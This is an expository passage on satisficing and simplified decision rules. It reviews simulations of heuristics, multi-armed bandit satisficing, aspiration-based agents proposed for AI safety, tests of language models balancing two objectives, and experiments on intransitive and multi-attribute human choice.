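An agent could also try to optimise how it searches. It might calculate the best threshold before it starts, but the calculation takes time, so it would first have to decide how long to calculate, and that decision takes time too. Radner called this a regression and concluded that at some level it no longer helps to assume that the agent searches optimally. The agent has to begin with some method that it did not choose by optimising.

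The regress applies to what an agent can do for itself. An outside observer with more time and information can still ask which threshold would serve the agent best. For example, an engineer could calculate a good threshold on a fast computer and build it into a slow device. Simon accepted such judgements. He said that comparing two ways of deciding usually requires a broader standard that covers both, and mentioned the survival value of a choice mechanism as one possibility.

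Artinger and colleagues argue that the right standard for judging a decision rule depends on the situation. When an agent knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities and can do the calculation, the standard is the optimal choice, and satisficing can fall short of it. When the problem is too large to solve, or nobody can list everything that might happen, there is no known optimum, so one can only compare how well rules perform against each other.

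Radner did this mathematically for a manager with several activities, each of which must stay above a minimum level. An activity tends to improve when she works on it and to decline when she doesn't. She always works on whichever activity is doing worst, a rule Radner called "putting out fires". Suppose each activity gains 3 points per period on average when she works on it and loses 1 point when she doesn't. Each then needs more than a quarter of her time, so she can sustain three activities but not four.

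Radner proved, under mild conditions, that if a manager can divide her time in some way that gives all the activities a chance of surviving indefinitely, putting out fires also gives them a chance. She needs no weights or forecasts. She must compare the activities' scores to find the worst, and which one is worst depends on the units she uses, but the condition for survival is the same in any units. The result doesn't show that her rule gives the highest chance of survival, and it doesn't cover a manager who would rather let one activity fail so that the others can do better.

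## Simulations and tests of agents that use simple or full decision rules

An agent with limited computation has a reason to simplify its decisions, but it also needs to know how much it loses by doing so. Researchers can measure this loss in simulations by applying several decision rules to the same choices and comparing the results with those of a full calculation.

### Counting the steps in a decision

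John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson simulated simple and full decision rules in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1988). They broke each rule into elementary operations, such as reading a number, adding, multiplying and comparing, and measured effort by the number of operations the rule used.

Suppose the mayor has ten plans, each scored on six criteria, and we count every operation equally. She already knows her weights and which criterion matters most, and no two plans tie on that criterion.

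| Rule | Reads | Multiplications | Additions | Comparisons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 60 | 60 | 50 | 9 | 179 |
| Equal weights | 60 | 0 | 50 | 9 | 119 |
| Lexicographic | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 19 |

Satisficing does not take a fixed number of operations. If the first plan meets all six aspiration levels, the mayor needs 12 operations, a read and a comparison for each criterion. If no plan passes and each one fails only on the last criterion she checks, she needs 120.

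Payne and colleagues tested the rules on choices between gambles. The payoff under each possible outcome served as a score, and the outcome's probability as its weight. They measured accuracy on a scale where random choice gets 0 and always picking the highest expected value gets 1. Besides the rules above, they tested the majority rule that produced a cycle for the mayor, and elimination by aspects, which discards every option below a cutoff on the most important criterion, then repeats this with the next criterion until one option remains.

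The best simple rule depended on how unequal the weights were. When one outcome was much more likely than the rest, the lexicographic rule was nearly as accurate as the weighted sum and took far less effort. When the outcomes were about equally likely, the equal-weights rule did better. Under a tight time limit, the weighted sum lost much of its accuracy, and the lexicographic rule and elimination by aspects did best.

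The table shows why time limits have this effect. Suppose the mayor can perform only 100 operations. Each plan takes her 17 operations to score by weighted sum, plus one to compare it with the best so far, so she finishes only five of the ten plans, in 89 operations. If the plans come in random order, there is a 50% chance that the best one is among the five she didn't score. With the lexicographic rule, she can look at all ten plans in 19 operations. When time is short, she can therefore do better by comparing every plan roughly than by scoring only some of them exactly.

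### Take-the-best

Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein studied a similar rule for judgements of fact in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996). The task was to say which of two German cities had more inhabitants, using cues such as whether a city is the capital or has a team in the top football league. A cue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs in which it points to one city.

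Their rule is called take-the-best. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) sets it out in four steps:

1. Order the cues by validity, highest first.
2. Look at the most valid cue not yet used.
3. If it favours one option, choose that option and stop.
4. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Take-the-best is a lexicographic rule that checks cues in order of validity. Once a cue favours one city, the rule ignores the remaining cues, even if they all favour the other city. Yet it was about as accurate as multiple regression, which estimates a weight for each cue and adds up the weighted cues, and it looked up fewer cues.

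The structure of the cues can explain this. Suppose four yes-or-no cues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each weight is larger than the sum of those after it, so the later cues can never outweigh an earlier one, and the weighted sum and the lexicographic rule choose the same option in every pair. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, they can disagree. If the first cue favours one city and the second and third favour the other, the lexicographic rule follows the first cue, but the weighted sum favours the other city by 5 to 4.

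A simpler rule can even do better on new cases when data are scarce. Regression estimates all its weights from a sample, so they partly reflect chance patterns in that sample. A rule with fewer numbers to estimate makes fewer such errors. But this advantage applies only to weights estimated from data. The mayor's weights express how much she cares about clean air and supply, so she doesn't have to estimate them from a sample. The result on cities therefore doesn't show that she could choose better plans by her own standards if she ignored air.

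### When a single criterion or equal weights do well

Robin Hogarth and Natalia Karelaia used a general analysis instead of particular data sets in *Heuristic and Linear Models of Judgment* (2007) and related papers. They found that judging by a single criterion works well when that criterion matters much more than the others or when the criteria are strongly correlated, and that equal weights work well when the criteria matter about equally.

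A small calculation shows the pattern. Suppose the true value of an option is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where the two scores have equal variance and correlation $r$. The correlation of the first score with the true value is

$$\frac{w_1 + r\,w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2r\,w_1w_2}},$$

and a similar formula holds for the unweighted sum $x_1 + x_2$. A correlation of 1 means that the simple rule ranks options exactly as the full one does.

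| True weights | Correlation between criteria | First criterion only | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

When the criteria rise and fall together, any reasonable rule works. When they conflict, the wrong simplification leads to poor decisions. An agent that uses only one criterion does badly if both matter equally, as does one that weights them equally when one matters much more.

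The results therefore depend on the choice of environment. If a researcher draws scores so that good qualities tend to go together, simple rules lose almost nothing. But people face many hard choices after discarding the dominated options. The remaining options are like the mayor's wind, mixed and coal plans, where more of one criterion means less of the other. Simulations that include many dominated options can thus make a single criterion look better than it would be for the mayor's final choice.

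### Rules that are optimal when each look has a price

Payne's and Gigerenzer's groups compared rules that people had already thought of. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (Krueger, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) instead used an algorithm to search for the best rule when each piece of information carries a penalty. The figures here are from this preprint; the journal version is *Identifying resource-rational heuristics for risky choice* (Krueger, Callaway and colleagues, 2024).

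In the Mouselab task, a player chooses among six gambles whose payoffs depend on which of four outcomes occurs. The player sees the probabilities, but the 24 payoffs are hidden. Each click reveals one payoff and costs a fixed fee. The four outcomes serve as criteria and their probabilities as weights, so the player never has to make a value tradeoff like the one between clean air and supply.

Krueger and colleagues modeled the process of choosing among gambles as a Markov decision process. The state is what the agent currently believes about the gambles. At each step, the agent can either click to reveal another payoff for a fee and update its beliefs, or stop and take the gamble with the highest expected payoff. Its reward is the payoff of that gamble minus the fees. A policy for this process is a decision rule, and the best policy is the best rule given the fees. The researchers used reinforcement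 learning to approximate the best policy in fifty conditions, which combined two levels of stakes, five levels of inequality among the probabilities and five fees. They then grouped similar sequences of clicks to see which rules had emerged.

The algorithm rediscovered two familiar rules. One was take-the-best, which here means comparing all six gambles on the most likely outcome alone. The other was the weighted sum, which it used almost only when clicks were free. It also found two mixtures:

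- The first mixture looks only at payoffs under the most likely outcome, like take-the-best, but stops at the first one that is high enough, like satisficing.
- The second starts in the same way and then checks the second most likely outcome for the most promising gambles.

Mixtures of satisficing and take-the-best emerge. The first mixture combines the two simplifications described at the start by dropping three of the four criteria and dividing scores on the fourth into acceptable and unacceptable.

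The charge for each click explains why the agent ignores unlikely outcomes and stops searching once it finds a good enough payoff. Suppose payoffs are evenly spread between 0 and 10 and each click takes 0.2 off the agent's score. If an outcome has a probability of 0.02, its payoff can change a gamble's expected value by at most 0.2, so looking at it is never worth the charge. If another outcome has a probability of 0.9, looking at one more gamble's payoff under that outcome has an expected gain of 0.9 times the gain in Radner's search problem. If $z$ is the best payoff found so far, the agent should stop once $z$ reaches about 7.9, where $0.9\,(10-z)^2/20 = 0.2$. The agent still aims for as many points as possible, but it acts as if its only goal were to reach that threshold on one criterion.

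Krueger and colleagues also gave the task to 2,368 people, about 47 in each condition, who made twenty choices each. People used all four rules and switched between them as the environment changed, much as the model did. As the fee rose from 1 to 8 points, they relied more on the most frugal mixture. As the stakes rose, they moved from that mixture to the one that checks a second outcome. When one outcome became much more likely than the others, they used take-the-best more often.

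People still earned only 57.1 per cent as many points as the model, and made 3.8 fewer clicks per choice on average. Some of this could reflect effort that the model leaves out, such as moving a mouse and remembering a number. But adding a hidden cost per click, set to match how few clicks people made, explained only 23 per cent of the gap. Another 63 per cent came from using the wrong rule for the situation, and more than half of that came from gambling without looking at anything. People therefore simplified in roughly the right direction, but often more than the measured costs could justify.

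The model doesn't explain how people find these rules. Finding the best rule takes far more computation than following it, and Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the general problem is intractable. They suggest that evolution and learning supply a limited stock of rules.

### Satisficing when the agent must learn by trying

In Mouselab, a click reveals an exact payoff, but often an agent can learn about an option only by choosing it, and each try gives a noisy result. The standard model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after a slot machine. An agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms, and each arm gives a random reward with an unknown average. The agent's regret is the total expected reward it loses by not always choosing the best arm.

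*Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) defines versions of the bandit problem for an agent that wants only a good enough arm, and relaxes the agent's goal in two ways. Satisfaction means that an arm's average reward reaches a threshold, even if another arm is better. Sufficiency means that the agent needs to be only, say, 95 per cent confident that an arm meets its standard. An agent that accepts this fixed chance of error can stop exploring after a finite number of tries, whereas one that insists on the best arm with certainty must keep returning to worse arms, although less and less often, because it might have misjudged them.

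No agent can be satisfied if its threshold is above the best arm's average, and Reverdy and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, examine what happens when it does. Their agent gives each arm $i$ the value

$$I_i = \rho_i\,(\bar r_i - S),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the share of past tries spent on that arm, $\bar r_i$ is its average reward so far and $S$ is the aspiration level. It then chooses the arm with the highest value.

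Suppose that after 100 tries an agent has the following record.

| Arm | Tries | Average reward | Value if $S = 0.45$ | Value if $S = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.5 | 0.030 | −0.24 |
| B | 30 | 0.4 | −0.015 | −0.15 |
| C | 10 | 0.3 | −0.015 | −0.06 |

With an aspiration level of 0.45, arm A is good enough and the agent stays with it. With a level of 0.9, every arm falls short, and the agent picks C, the arm with the worst record, because it has tried C least. This is sensible early on, when C's poor record might be bad luck, but the agent keeps spreading its tries until each arm's share is in inverse proportion to its shortfall. If the averages in the table are the true ones, the agent eventually chooses A about 41 per cent of the time, B 32 per cent and C 27 per cent. It then earns about 0.41 per try instead of 0.5, so its regret grows in proportion to time.

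Shinriki and colleagues found the same in 1,000 simulations with eight arms whose chances of giving a reward ranged evenly from 0 to 1. Regret grew linearly when the aspiration level was fixed at 1.0, but was low when the level was halfway between the average rewards of the two best arms. An earlier proof by Tamatsukuri and Takahashi shows that regret stays below a fixed limit at that level. But to set its level there, an agent would already have to know how good the two best arms are, which is much of what it needs to learn.

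A version that lowers the level as evidence accumulates avoids this requirement. It moves the level closer to the best observed average as the data make it less plausible that another arm is better. For the record in the table, a starting level of 0.9 falls to about 0.66, and the agent still tries C. With ten times as many tries and the same shares and averages, the level would fall to just above 0.5 and the agent would choose A. In the simulations with a starting level of 1.0, this version had much less regret than the fixed-level version.

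The adjustment makes precise Simon's vague principle that aspirations fall when an agent can't meet them. It works for one criterion with rewards of 0 or 1 and arms that never change. Shinriki and colleagues have not proved that their way of lowering the level is the best. Its usefulness also depends on the agent's goal, since they note that continued exploration is reasonable for an agent that cares only about reaching its level but excessive for one that would rather take the best arm it has found.

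With several criteria, an arm's score on one can help the agent reject it on another. In *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit*, Hüyük and Tekin (2019) study an agent that ranks arms lexicographically by expected reward. Without prior knowledge, the agent can never be sure that two arms tie exactly on the first objective, however often it tries them, or, therefore, that the second objective should count. Hüyük and Tekin solve this by giving the agent a level for each objective, slightly below what the best arm achieves. The agent chooses among arms whose average rewards reach every level, within a margin that shrinks as it learns. If no arm qualifies, it tries them all in turn.

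In effect, the agent follows its order of priority by satisficing on every objective at once. Its regret stays below a fixed limit, and an arm that misses any one level by a wide margin takes few tries to reject, because the number needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the shortfall. If an arm misses the first level by 0.05 and the second by 0.5, rejecting it on the second takes about a hundredth as many tries. More criteria can therefore make learning faster, even though they make weighing the options harder. But the agent still needs suitable levels in advance, as it does with one criterion.

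### Keeping several totals within an acceptable range

For some criteria, neither more nor less is always better. A recipe, for example, needs the right amount of salt. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent for such tasks. The agent acts over several steps, each of which adds to its total on each criterion. The user specifies an aspiration set, which is a convex region of acceptable expected totals. (A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) The agent must keep its expected totals inside this region, and it never combines the criteria into one number.

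For two criteria, the method starts with three reference policies, whose expected totals are the corners of a triangle. The agent can reach any point in the triangle by choosing among the three at random with the right probabilities. Suppose the mayor wants expected scores between 4.5 and 5.5 on both air and supply. She can use wind (9, 2), coal (2, 9) and the small mixed plan (4, 4) as reference policies. Choosing each with equal probability gives expected scores of (5, 5), the middle of her aspiration set. With $d$ criteria, the agent needs $d+1$ reference policies.

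At each step the agent then does the following:

1. It picks one candidate action freely, by any method it likes. It also picks a candidate for each corner, to pull the expected totals back in that direction if the free choice pushes them away.
2. For each candidate, it moves a copy of the aspiration set to where the totals could still end up after that action, and shrinks the copy if it doesn't fit.
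3. It finds probabilities for the candidates that keep the average of these copies inside the original set, with the free candidate as likely as possible.
4. It draws an action, sees the result and carries a suitably moved and shrunk copy of the set into the next step.

If a task has enough slack, the free candidate needs little correction. Suppose a city wants to add 12 units of supply over ten building stages, each of which can add 0, 1 or 2 units. It can skip the first stage, because the other nine can still add as many as 18 units. If it skips the first four, it must add 2 units in each of the remaining six.

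Dima and colleagues want this freedom for the sake of safety. An agent that maximises an imperfect measure may find an extreme action that scores well and does harm. Their agent can use its free choices to avoid side effects, stay close to what people usually do, or keep out of states from which it could make its surroundings very unpredictable. They advise against maximising these safety measures too, and suggest choosing actions at random, with better actions more likely. The task gives the agent no quantity to maximise, although the method uses optimisation internally to find reference policies and to make the free candidate as likely as possible.

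The guarantee covers only averages. None of the three plans in the mayor's mixture has both scores between 4.5 and 5.5, so whichever one she draws will miss her range. A limit on the expected air score has the same problem. To reduce it, Dima and colleagues suggest that the agent use its freedom to favour actions that make the totals less variable.

Using averages also lets the method avoid the computational difficulty of meeting aspiration levels on several criteria. When a city wanted both the cost and the damage of a power line to be at most half of a fixed total, finding such a line was as hard as the partition problem. If only the expected amounts have to meet the limit, the city can toss a coin between a line that is all tunnels and one that is all overland. Each amount is then half the total on average, though the line the city builds will still be all tunnels or all overland. For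 the general method, the work of preparing a task grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states. Dima and colleagues could not prove how long it takes to find the reference policies, but their trials on random environments suggest that the number of attempts grows in proportion to the number of criteria. They did not test whether these agents are safer than agents that maximise.

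### Language models with two objectives

Researchers must infer from a language model's behavior how it handles several objectives, because nobody programs it with an explicit decision rule. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four tasks. Each model had ten 100-step trials of each task. After each step, the model saw the current amounts and its reward, and replied with how much to consume or harvest next.

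| Task | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | Harvest food without stopping it from growing back | Both models did worse than they could have, but did not exhaust the food |
| One target | Keep one quantity near a target despite random changes | Both models largely succeeded |
| Two targets | Keep two independent quantities near their targets | Both often pushed one far above its target and neglected the other |
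| Diminishing returns | Divide a limited harvest between two objectives, each worth less as its total grows | Both often put everything into one objective, less so when told to balance |

The failures usually began after a period of success. In one trial with two targets, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units of the second quantity at step 31, then 20, then 25, and continued this pattern with a few interruptions until it consumed 325 at step 99. It ended 10,978 units above the target for that quantity and only 3 above the other target. In a trial with diminishing returns, Claude 3.5 Haiku split its ten units evenly at step 4, moved to nine and one by step 8, and gave everything to the first objective from step 11, finishing with totals of 1,076 and 154. GPT-4o mini did much the same in a trial with instructions to balance the objectives, and finished with 125 and 1,105.

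These numbers come from trials that Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose to illustrate the failures. They released the raw data, but the paper doesn't report average scores or how often the models failed. Both models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose think that the models appear to balance several objectives but have an underlying bias towards maximising one. They suggest that training may add up different rewards linearly, which can make it optimal to concentrate on a single objective, as with the weighted sums that never select the mixed plan. They also suggest that a model may start to imitate its own recent actions. The published sequences fit imitation at least as well. In the last example, GPT-4o mini's harvest of the first objective went 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and then stayed at 0, which looks like the model continuing a pattern until it could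 go no further.

Insufficient computation is a less likely cause. Each task had at most two quantities, the arithmetic was simple, and the models handled the same tasks correctly at first. Their context windows also had plenty of room left. To test whether a model is imitating its earlier actions or prefers one objective, a researcher could give it the same amounts and instructions without the record of those actions. If it went back to balancing the objectives, imitation would be the better explanation.

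## Experiments on how people choose between options with several attributes

Psychologists and economists who study people also see only what someone chooses and have to infer the rule behind it. Suppose a mayor swaps the mixed plan for wind and later swaps back. She may have several criteria that no single number combines, or she may have one utility function and apply it carelessly. (Experimenters usually call criteria attributes.)

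### What choices alone can show

A single ranking can explain a person's choices from every possible menu only if the option she takes from a menu is also the one she takes from any smaller menu that still contains it. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If her choices break it, an observer who knows nothing else about her can still explain them by supposing that she uses different rankings for different menus. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) works out how many rankings such an explanation needs.

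With $N$ options, $N-1$ rankings are enough to explain any pattern of choices. Let $b$ be an option that the person does not choose when all $N$ are available. For each other option $a$, we use a ranking that puts $a$ first and $b$ second. If she chooses some $a$ from a menu, the ranking with $a$ first explains it. If she chooses $b$, the menu must lack some option $x$, and the ranking with $x$ first puts $b$ above everything that remains.

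Three rankings are therefore enough to explain any choices the mayor could make among her four plans. Suppose she chooses the small mixed plan over the mixed plan, which is better on both criteria, but wouldn't choose the small mixed plan from all four. A ranking with wind first and the small mixed plan second explains this, although no preference about air and power would produce that ranking.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that as $N$ grows, almost all patterns of choice need the full $N-1$ rankings, so a pattern that needs only two is informative. In their example, a diner orders chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. Two rankings explain his choices, and he has a plausible reason to switch between them, since a kitchen that serves frog's legs can probably cook a steak well.

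But the number of rankings doesn't reliably show how many criteria a person uses. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, because she likes cake and doesn't want to look greedy, has two motives. Explaining her choices among $N$ slices takes $\log_2 N$ rankings, rounded up, or four for sixteen slices. Explaining the choices of a voter who always picks the median candidate takes more than $N - 6\sqrt{N}$ rankings for $N$ candidates. Kalai and colleagues think two opposed rankings that the voter balances against each other would explain his choices better. Their method can't express this, because it lets only one ranking govern each choice.

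We also can't always tell from people's choices which criteria they use. Suppose the mayor picks the plan with the cleanest air if its air score is at least 6, and otherwise chooses by supply. She uses two criteria, but a single ranking (wind, coal, mixed, small mixed) matches all her choices.

*Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* allows several utility functions to act together in one choice, and their combined effect can depend on the menu. It shows that at most five "reasons" are enough for each "mistake", under an assumption about scales and setting aside exceptional cases. A model with several criteria and this much freedom can fit nearly any set of choices. To learn something from an experiment, researchers have to commit to a model specific enough to be proved wrong, or else record what people do while choosing.

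### Tversky's gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky used a narrow model, the lexicographic semiorder, in which a person chooses by the most important attribute if the options differ on it by more than some threshold, and otherwise by the next attribute. The threshold, which an ordinary lexicographic rule lacks, makes cycles of preference possible, because several differences that are each below the threshold can add up to one that exceeds it.

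Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, built five gambles to bring out such cycles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. This made a 25-cent difference in the prize obvious but a 1/24 difference in the chance hard to see. Tversky expected some people to choose the higher prize when comparing gambles next to each other in the table, but the higher chance when comparing a with e.

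Tversky tried this on eighteen Harvard undergraduates and invited back the eight who showed the pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair twenty times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, and the violation of transitivity was statistically significant for five. The first student chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but a over e only 15 per cent. When Tversky asked another student how he had chosen, the student described the semiorder almost exactly. The student did not think it would make his choices intransitive, though he wasn't sure.

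Tversky argued that selecting the students did not bias the test of any one of them, since he tested them on new choices. He was right, but this does not show how common such cycles are. Five or six students out of eighteen is a modest share for gambles designed to produce cycles, and the share depends on the design. In a new group of 36 students, 13 passed the screening test with these gambles, compared with 6 when the steps in probability were twice as large and 8 when the steps in the prize were smaller.

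In a second experiment, 36 students chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky kept the fifteen students who best fitted the model and created new applicant profiles around each student's estimated threshold. Their choices formed a cycle in 30.7 per cent of all sets of three applicants. He estimated that a transitive chooser who sometimes errs would have produced cycles in 19.9 per cent, while the semiorder predicted 30.2 per cent. However, the instructions had told the students that intellectual ability would naturally matter most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which comes close to recommending a semiorder.

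Tversky also proved that people can have cycles without ignoring anything. Suppose a person compares two options one attribute at a time, applies a function $\phi_i$ to the difference on each attribute, and prefers $x$ to $y$ when

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_i\bigl(u_i(x_i) - u_i(y_i)\bigr) > 0.$$

With three or more attributes, her preferences are transitive only if every $\phi_i$ is linear. With two, the functions may be curved, but they must have the same shape up to a change of units. For example, a mayor who squares differences in air and doubles differences in supply can have preferences that form a cycle, even though she uses every score in every comparison. Suppose three plans score (2, 8), (4, 5) and (6, 2) on air and supply. Between neighbouring plans, the advantage in supply counts 6 and the advantage in air counts 4, so she prefers the first plan to the second and the second to the third.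 Between the first and the third, supply counts 12 and air counts 16, so she prefers the third.

### Whether the cycles were real

A person's majority choices can form a cycle even if her preferences are transitive at every moment. Suppose her ranking of three gambles changes from day to day, and is x, y, z on a third of days, y, z, x on another third, and z, x, y on the rest. Each ranking is transitive, but she will choose x over y two-thirds of the time, and will choose y over z and z over x just as often. The mayor's cycle arose in the same way when she counted criteria, with criteria in place of days.

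Such changes of mind can explain cyclic choices only up to a limit. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "x over y", "y over z" and "z over x", so the three frequencies can't add up to more than 2, except by chance. In Tversky's published data, the first student chose a over c 70 per cent of the time, c over e 60 per cent and e over a 85 per cent, which adds up to 2.15. With twenty choices per pair, chance typically moves such a total by about 0.17, so this excess means little. Two other students reach 2.35, more than two standard errors over the limit. Those totals are harder to dismiss, but each student's record contains ten sets of three gambles, and the largest of many totals tends to be high by luck.

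In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) re-examined Tversky's data and more than twenty other studies of people and animals, and concluded that there was no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) traced part of the controversy to Tversky's statistics, which did not allow each participant to have a different true order of preference.

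Birnbaum (2010) later tested the semiorder with new kinds of gambles and found few people whose choices fitted any version of it. Very few showed the cycles that the priority heuristic, a popular variant, predicts. The most common patterns fitted a model in which a person gives each gamble a single value and chooses the gamble with the higher value.

Even a genuine cycle would not show that Tversky's gamblers had two separate aims. The chance of winning and the prize both matter because they bring in money, and someone who wants only money can use a semiorder as a shortcut. The experiment with applicants was a better test for separate aims, since emotional stability is not a component of intellectual ability. But in both experiments, a cycle is only evidence that a person doesn't apply one utility function consistently. It doesn't show whether she lacks such a function or has one and applies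 it badly.

### What people look up before they choose

In a 1976 study, John Payne recorded how participants went about choosing an apartment. He used an information board, a grid of options and attributes in which every entry stays hidden until the participant asks to see it.

The order and number of requests give clues to the rule a person uses. Someone who weighs every attribute needs every entry, so she looks up the same number for each apartment. Someone who eliminates might check all the rents first, drop the expensive apartments and never look up their size. An uneven number of requests per apartment is therefore a sign of elimination.

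*Contingent Decision Behavior* (Payne, 1982) reviews this study and the ones that followed. With two options, people tended to use rules in which a good score on one attribute can make up for a bad score on another. With more options, they turned to eliminating options. This shift appeared in 17 of the 18 participants in the 1976 study and in 14 of 25 in a 1978 study. Participants differed more in whether they worked through the board by option or by attribute.

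Adding attributes did not have the same effect. Payne found that people did not switch decision rules when he gave more attributes for each apartment. Olshavsky found the same in 1979, although participants in that study became more selective about which attributes they looked at. Other studies in the review found that extra attributes made people's choices more variable and worse, but made people more confident in them.

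People seem to respond to extra options by discarding options and to extra attributes by neglecting attributes. This difference is hard to explain if people change rules only to save effort. By a simple count of operations, doubling the number of options adds as much work to a weighted sum as doubling the number of attributes, so both changes should push people towards elimination equally.

The way an experimenter or a shop presents information also affects how people use it. Russo found that supermarket shoppers made more use of unit prices when the shop put them together in an organised list. Bettman and Kakkar found that people gather information in whatever order the display encourages. An experiment that uses a board with hidden entries could therefore cause some of the behaviour it records, because uncovering entries takes effort that reading a printed table does not. But Pachur's (2022)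 results suggest that even when all the information is in view, using it can take enough mental effort to favour a rule without tradeoffs.

Information boards can help researchers distinguish elimination from weighing, which is often impossible from final choices alone. It is harder to infer from them what a person wants. A participant who rejects every apartment above a certain rent may be unwilling to trade rent against size, or she may be willing but skip expensive apartments to save time because she expects that she would rarely choose one. Even in the Mouselab gambles, where the only aim was to earn points, following the best rules meant leaving most of the payoffs unread.

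### Watching people stop searching

A satisficer stops at the first option that is good enough, but an observer can't tell from her final choice alone that she did so. If the order of search is unknown, any option she chose could have been the first satisfactory one she saw. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) solved this problem in *Search and Satisficing* by recording provisional choices.

In one experiment, students at New York University chose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money, each written out in words as a sum with three or seven additions and subtractions. Everyone prefers more money, so mistakes were easy to identify. In a version with no time limit, students missed the best option in almost 38 per cent of rounds and on average gave up $3.12, or 17 per cent of the most they could have won. With 40 sums of seven operations each, they missed it 65 per cent of the time.

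In the main experiment, 76 students could change their selection as often as they liked for two minutes. The computer picked a random moment in that period and counted whatever the student had selected then. Students therefore had a reason to keep the best sum found so far selected at all times, and the sequence of selections became a record of the search. In *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, Caplin and Dean (2011) had worked out which sequences are consistent with looking at options one by one. When the options are amounts of money, each switch must be to a sum at least as large as the last.

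For 68 of the 76 students, the switches fitted this condition better than at least 95 per cent of simulated random sequences did. Caplin and colleagues then estimated a reservation level for these 68 in each experimental condition, the value above which they stop and below which they continue. The estimates ranged from $6.36 for ten long sums to $15.54 for forty short ones. This stopping rule matched about 86 per cent of observations with short sums and 78 per cent with long ones, compared with 50 per cent for stopping at random.

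These percentages are impressive for a model with only one number per condition, an average reservation level applied to everyone. But the researchers measured the fit on the same observations they had used to estimate the levels, and six of the 68 students followed the rule less than half the time.

Two other explanations fit the results less well. Students who found a large sum at once stopped early, whereas they would have kept looking if they had searched for a fixed time. The other explanation, that students examined every option but made errors in arithmetic, required very large errors. Even with such errors, the fitted model predicted better results in the long, complicated lists than the students achieved, and it didn't explain why they nearly always switched to larger sums.

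The students do not seem to have searched optimally either. As in Radner's search problem, the optimal reservation level depends on the effort of examining one more option, not on the length of the list. In the untimed version, however, the estimated level for short sums rose from $10.05 with ten options to $16.38 with forty. The amounts came from a known distribution with an average of about $4, so one can calculate the expected gain from examining another sum. A student who cares only about expected winnings should stop at $10.05 if examining another sum takes about 32 cents' worth of effort, and at $16.38 if it takes about 6 cents' worth. The sums were equally hard in both lists, so it is hard to see why the effort would fall by four-fifths. The random cutoff in the main experiment should also have made the level decline during a round, but Caplin and colleagues found no sign of this.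 They suggest that students used a rule of thumb that works adequately in many settings, as Simon had proposed.

Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked the eyes of people choosing under time pressure. They found that people were good at picking the best of the items they had looked at. People's rule for when to stop looking combined features of satisficing and optimal search.

Caplin's experiment separates limited search from noisy evaluation more clearly than any information board. It supports Simon's idea of a threshold, but because each option has only one value, it can't test whether people set a separate aspiration level for each criterion. *A Satisficing Choice Model* comes closer to testing this. It models search and evaluation together, using data on both from an experiment with products, and includes a conjunctive rule, under which a product must be acceptable on every attribute.

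### How a third option changes the choice between two

Suppose a city asks its residents to choose between wind, at (9, 2), and the mixed plan, at (5, 5), and then adds the small mixed plan, at (4, 4). Nobody has a reason to choose the small mixed plan, since the mixed plan dominates it, though wind does not. In the attraction effect, adding such a decoy makes more people choose the option that dominates it, here the mixed plan. In the compromise effect, the city instead adds coal, at (2, 9), and more people choose the mixed plan over wind because it is now the middle option.

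The attraction effect is stronger evidence than ordinary inconsistency that people's preferences depend on the options offered. Suppose each resident has a ranking that may vary from day to day but doesn't depend on which plans are offered. Anyone who ranks the mixed plan first among three plans also ranks it above wind, so adding a third plan can't increase the share who choose the mixed plan. If that share does rise, rankings of this kind can't explain it, however much they vary. The compromise effect can be weaker evidence. If coal takes more votes from wind than from the mixed plan, the mixed plan gains on wind even though its own share falls. Differences between residents could explain that.

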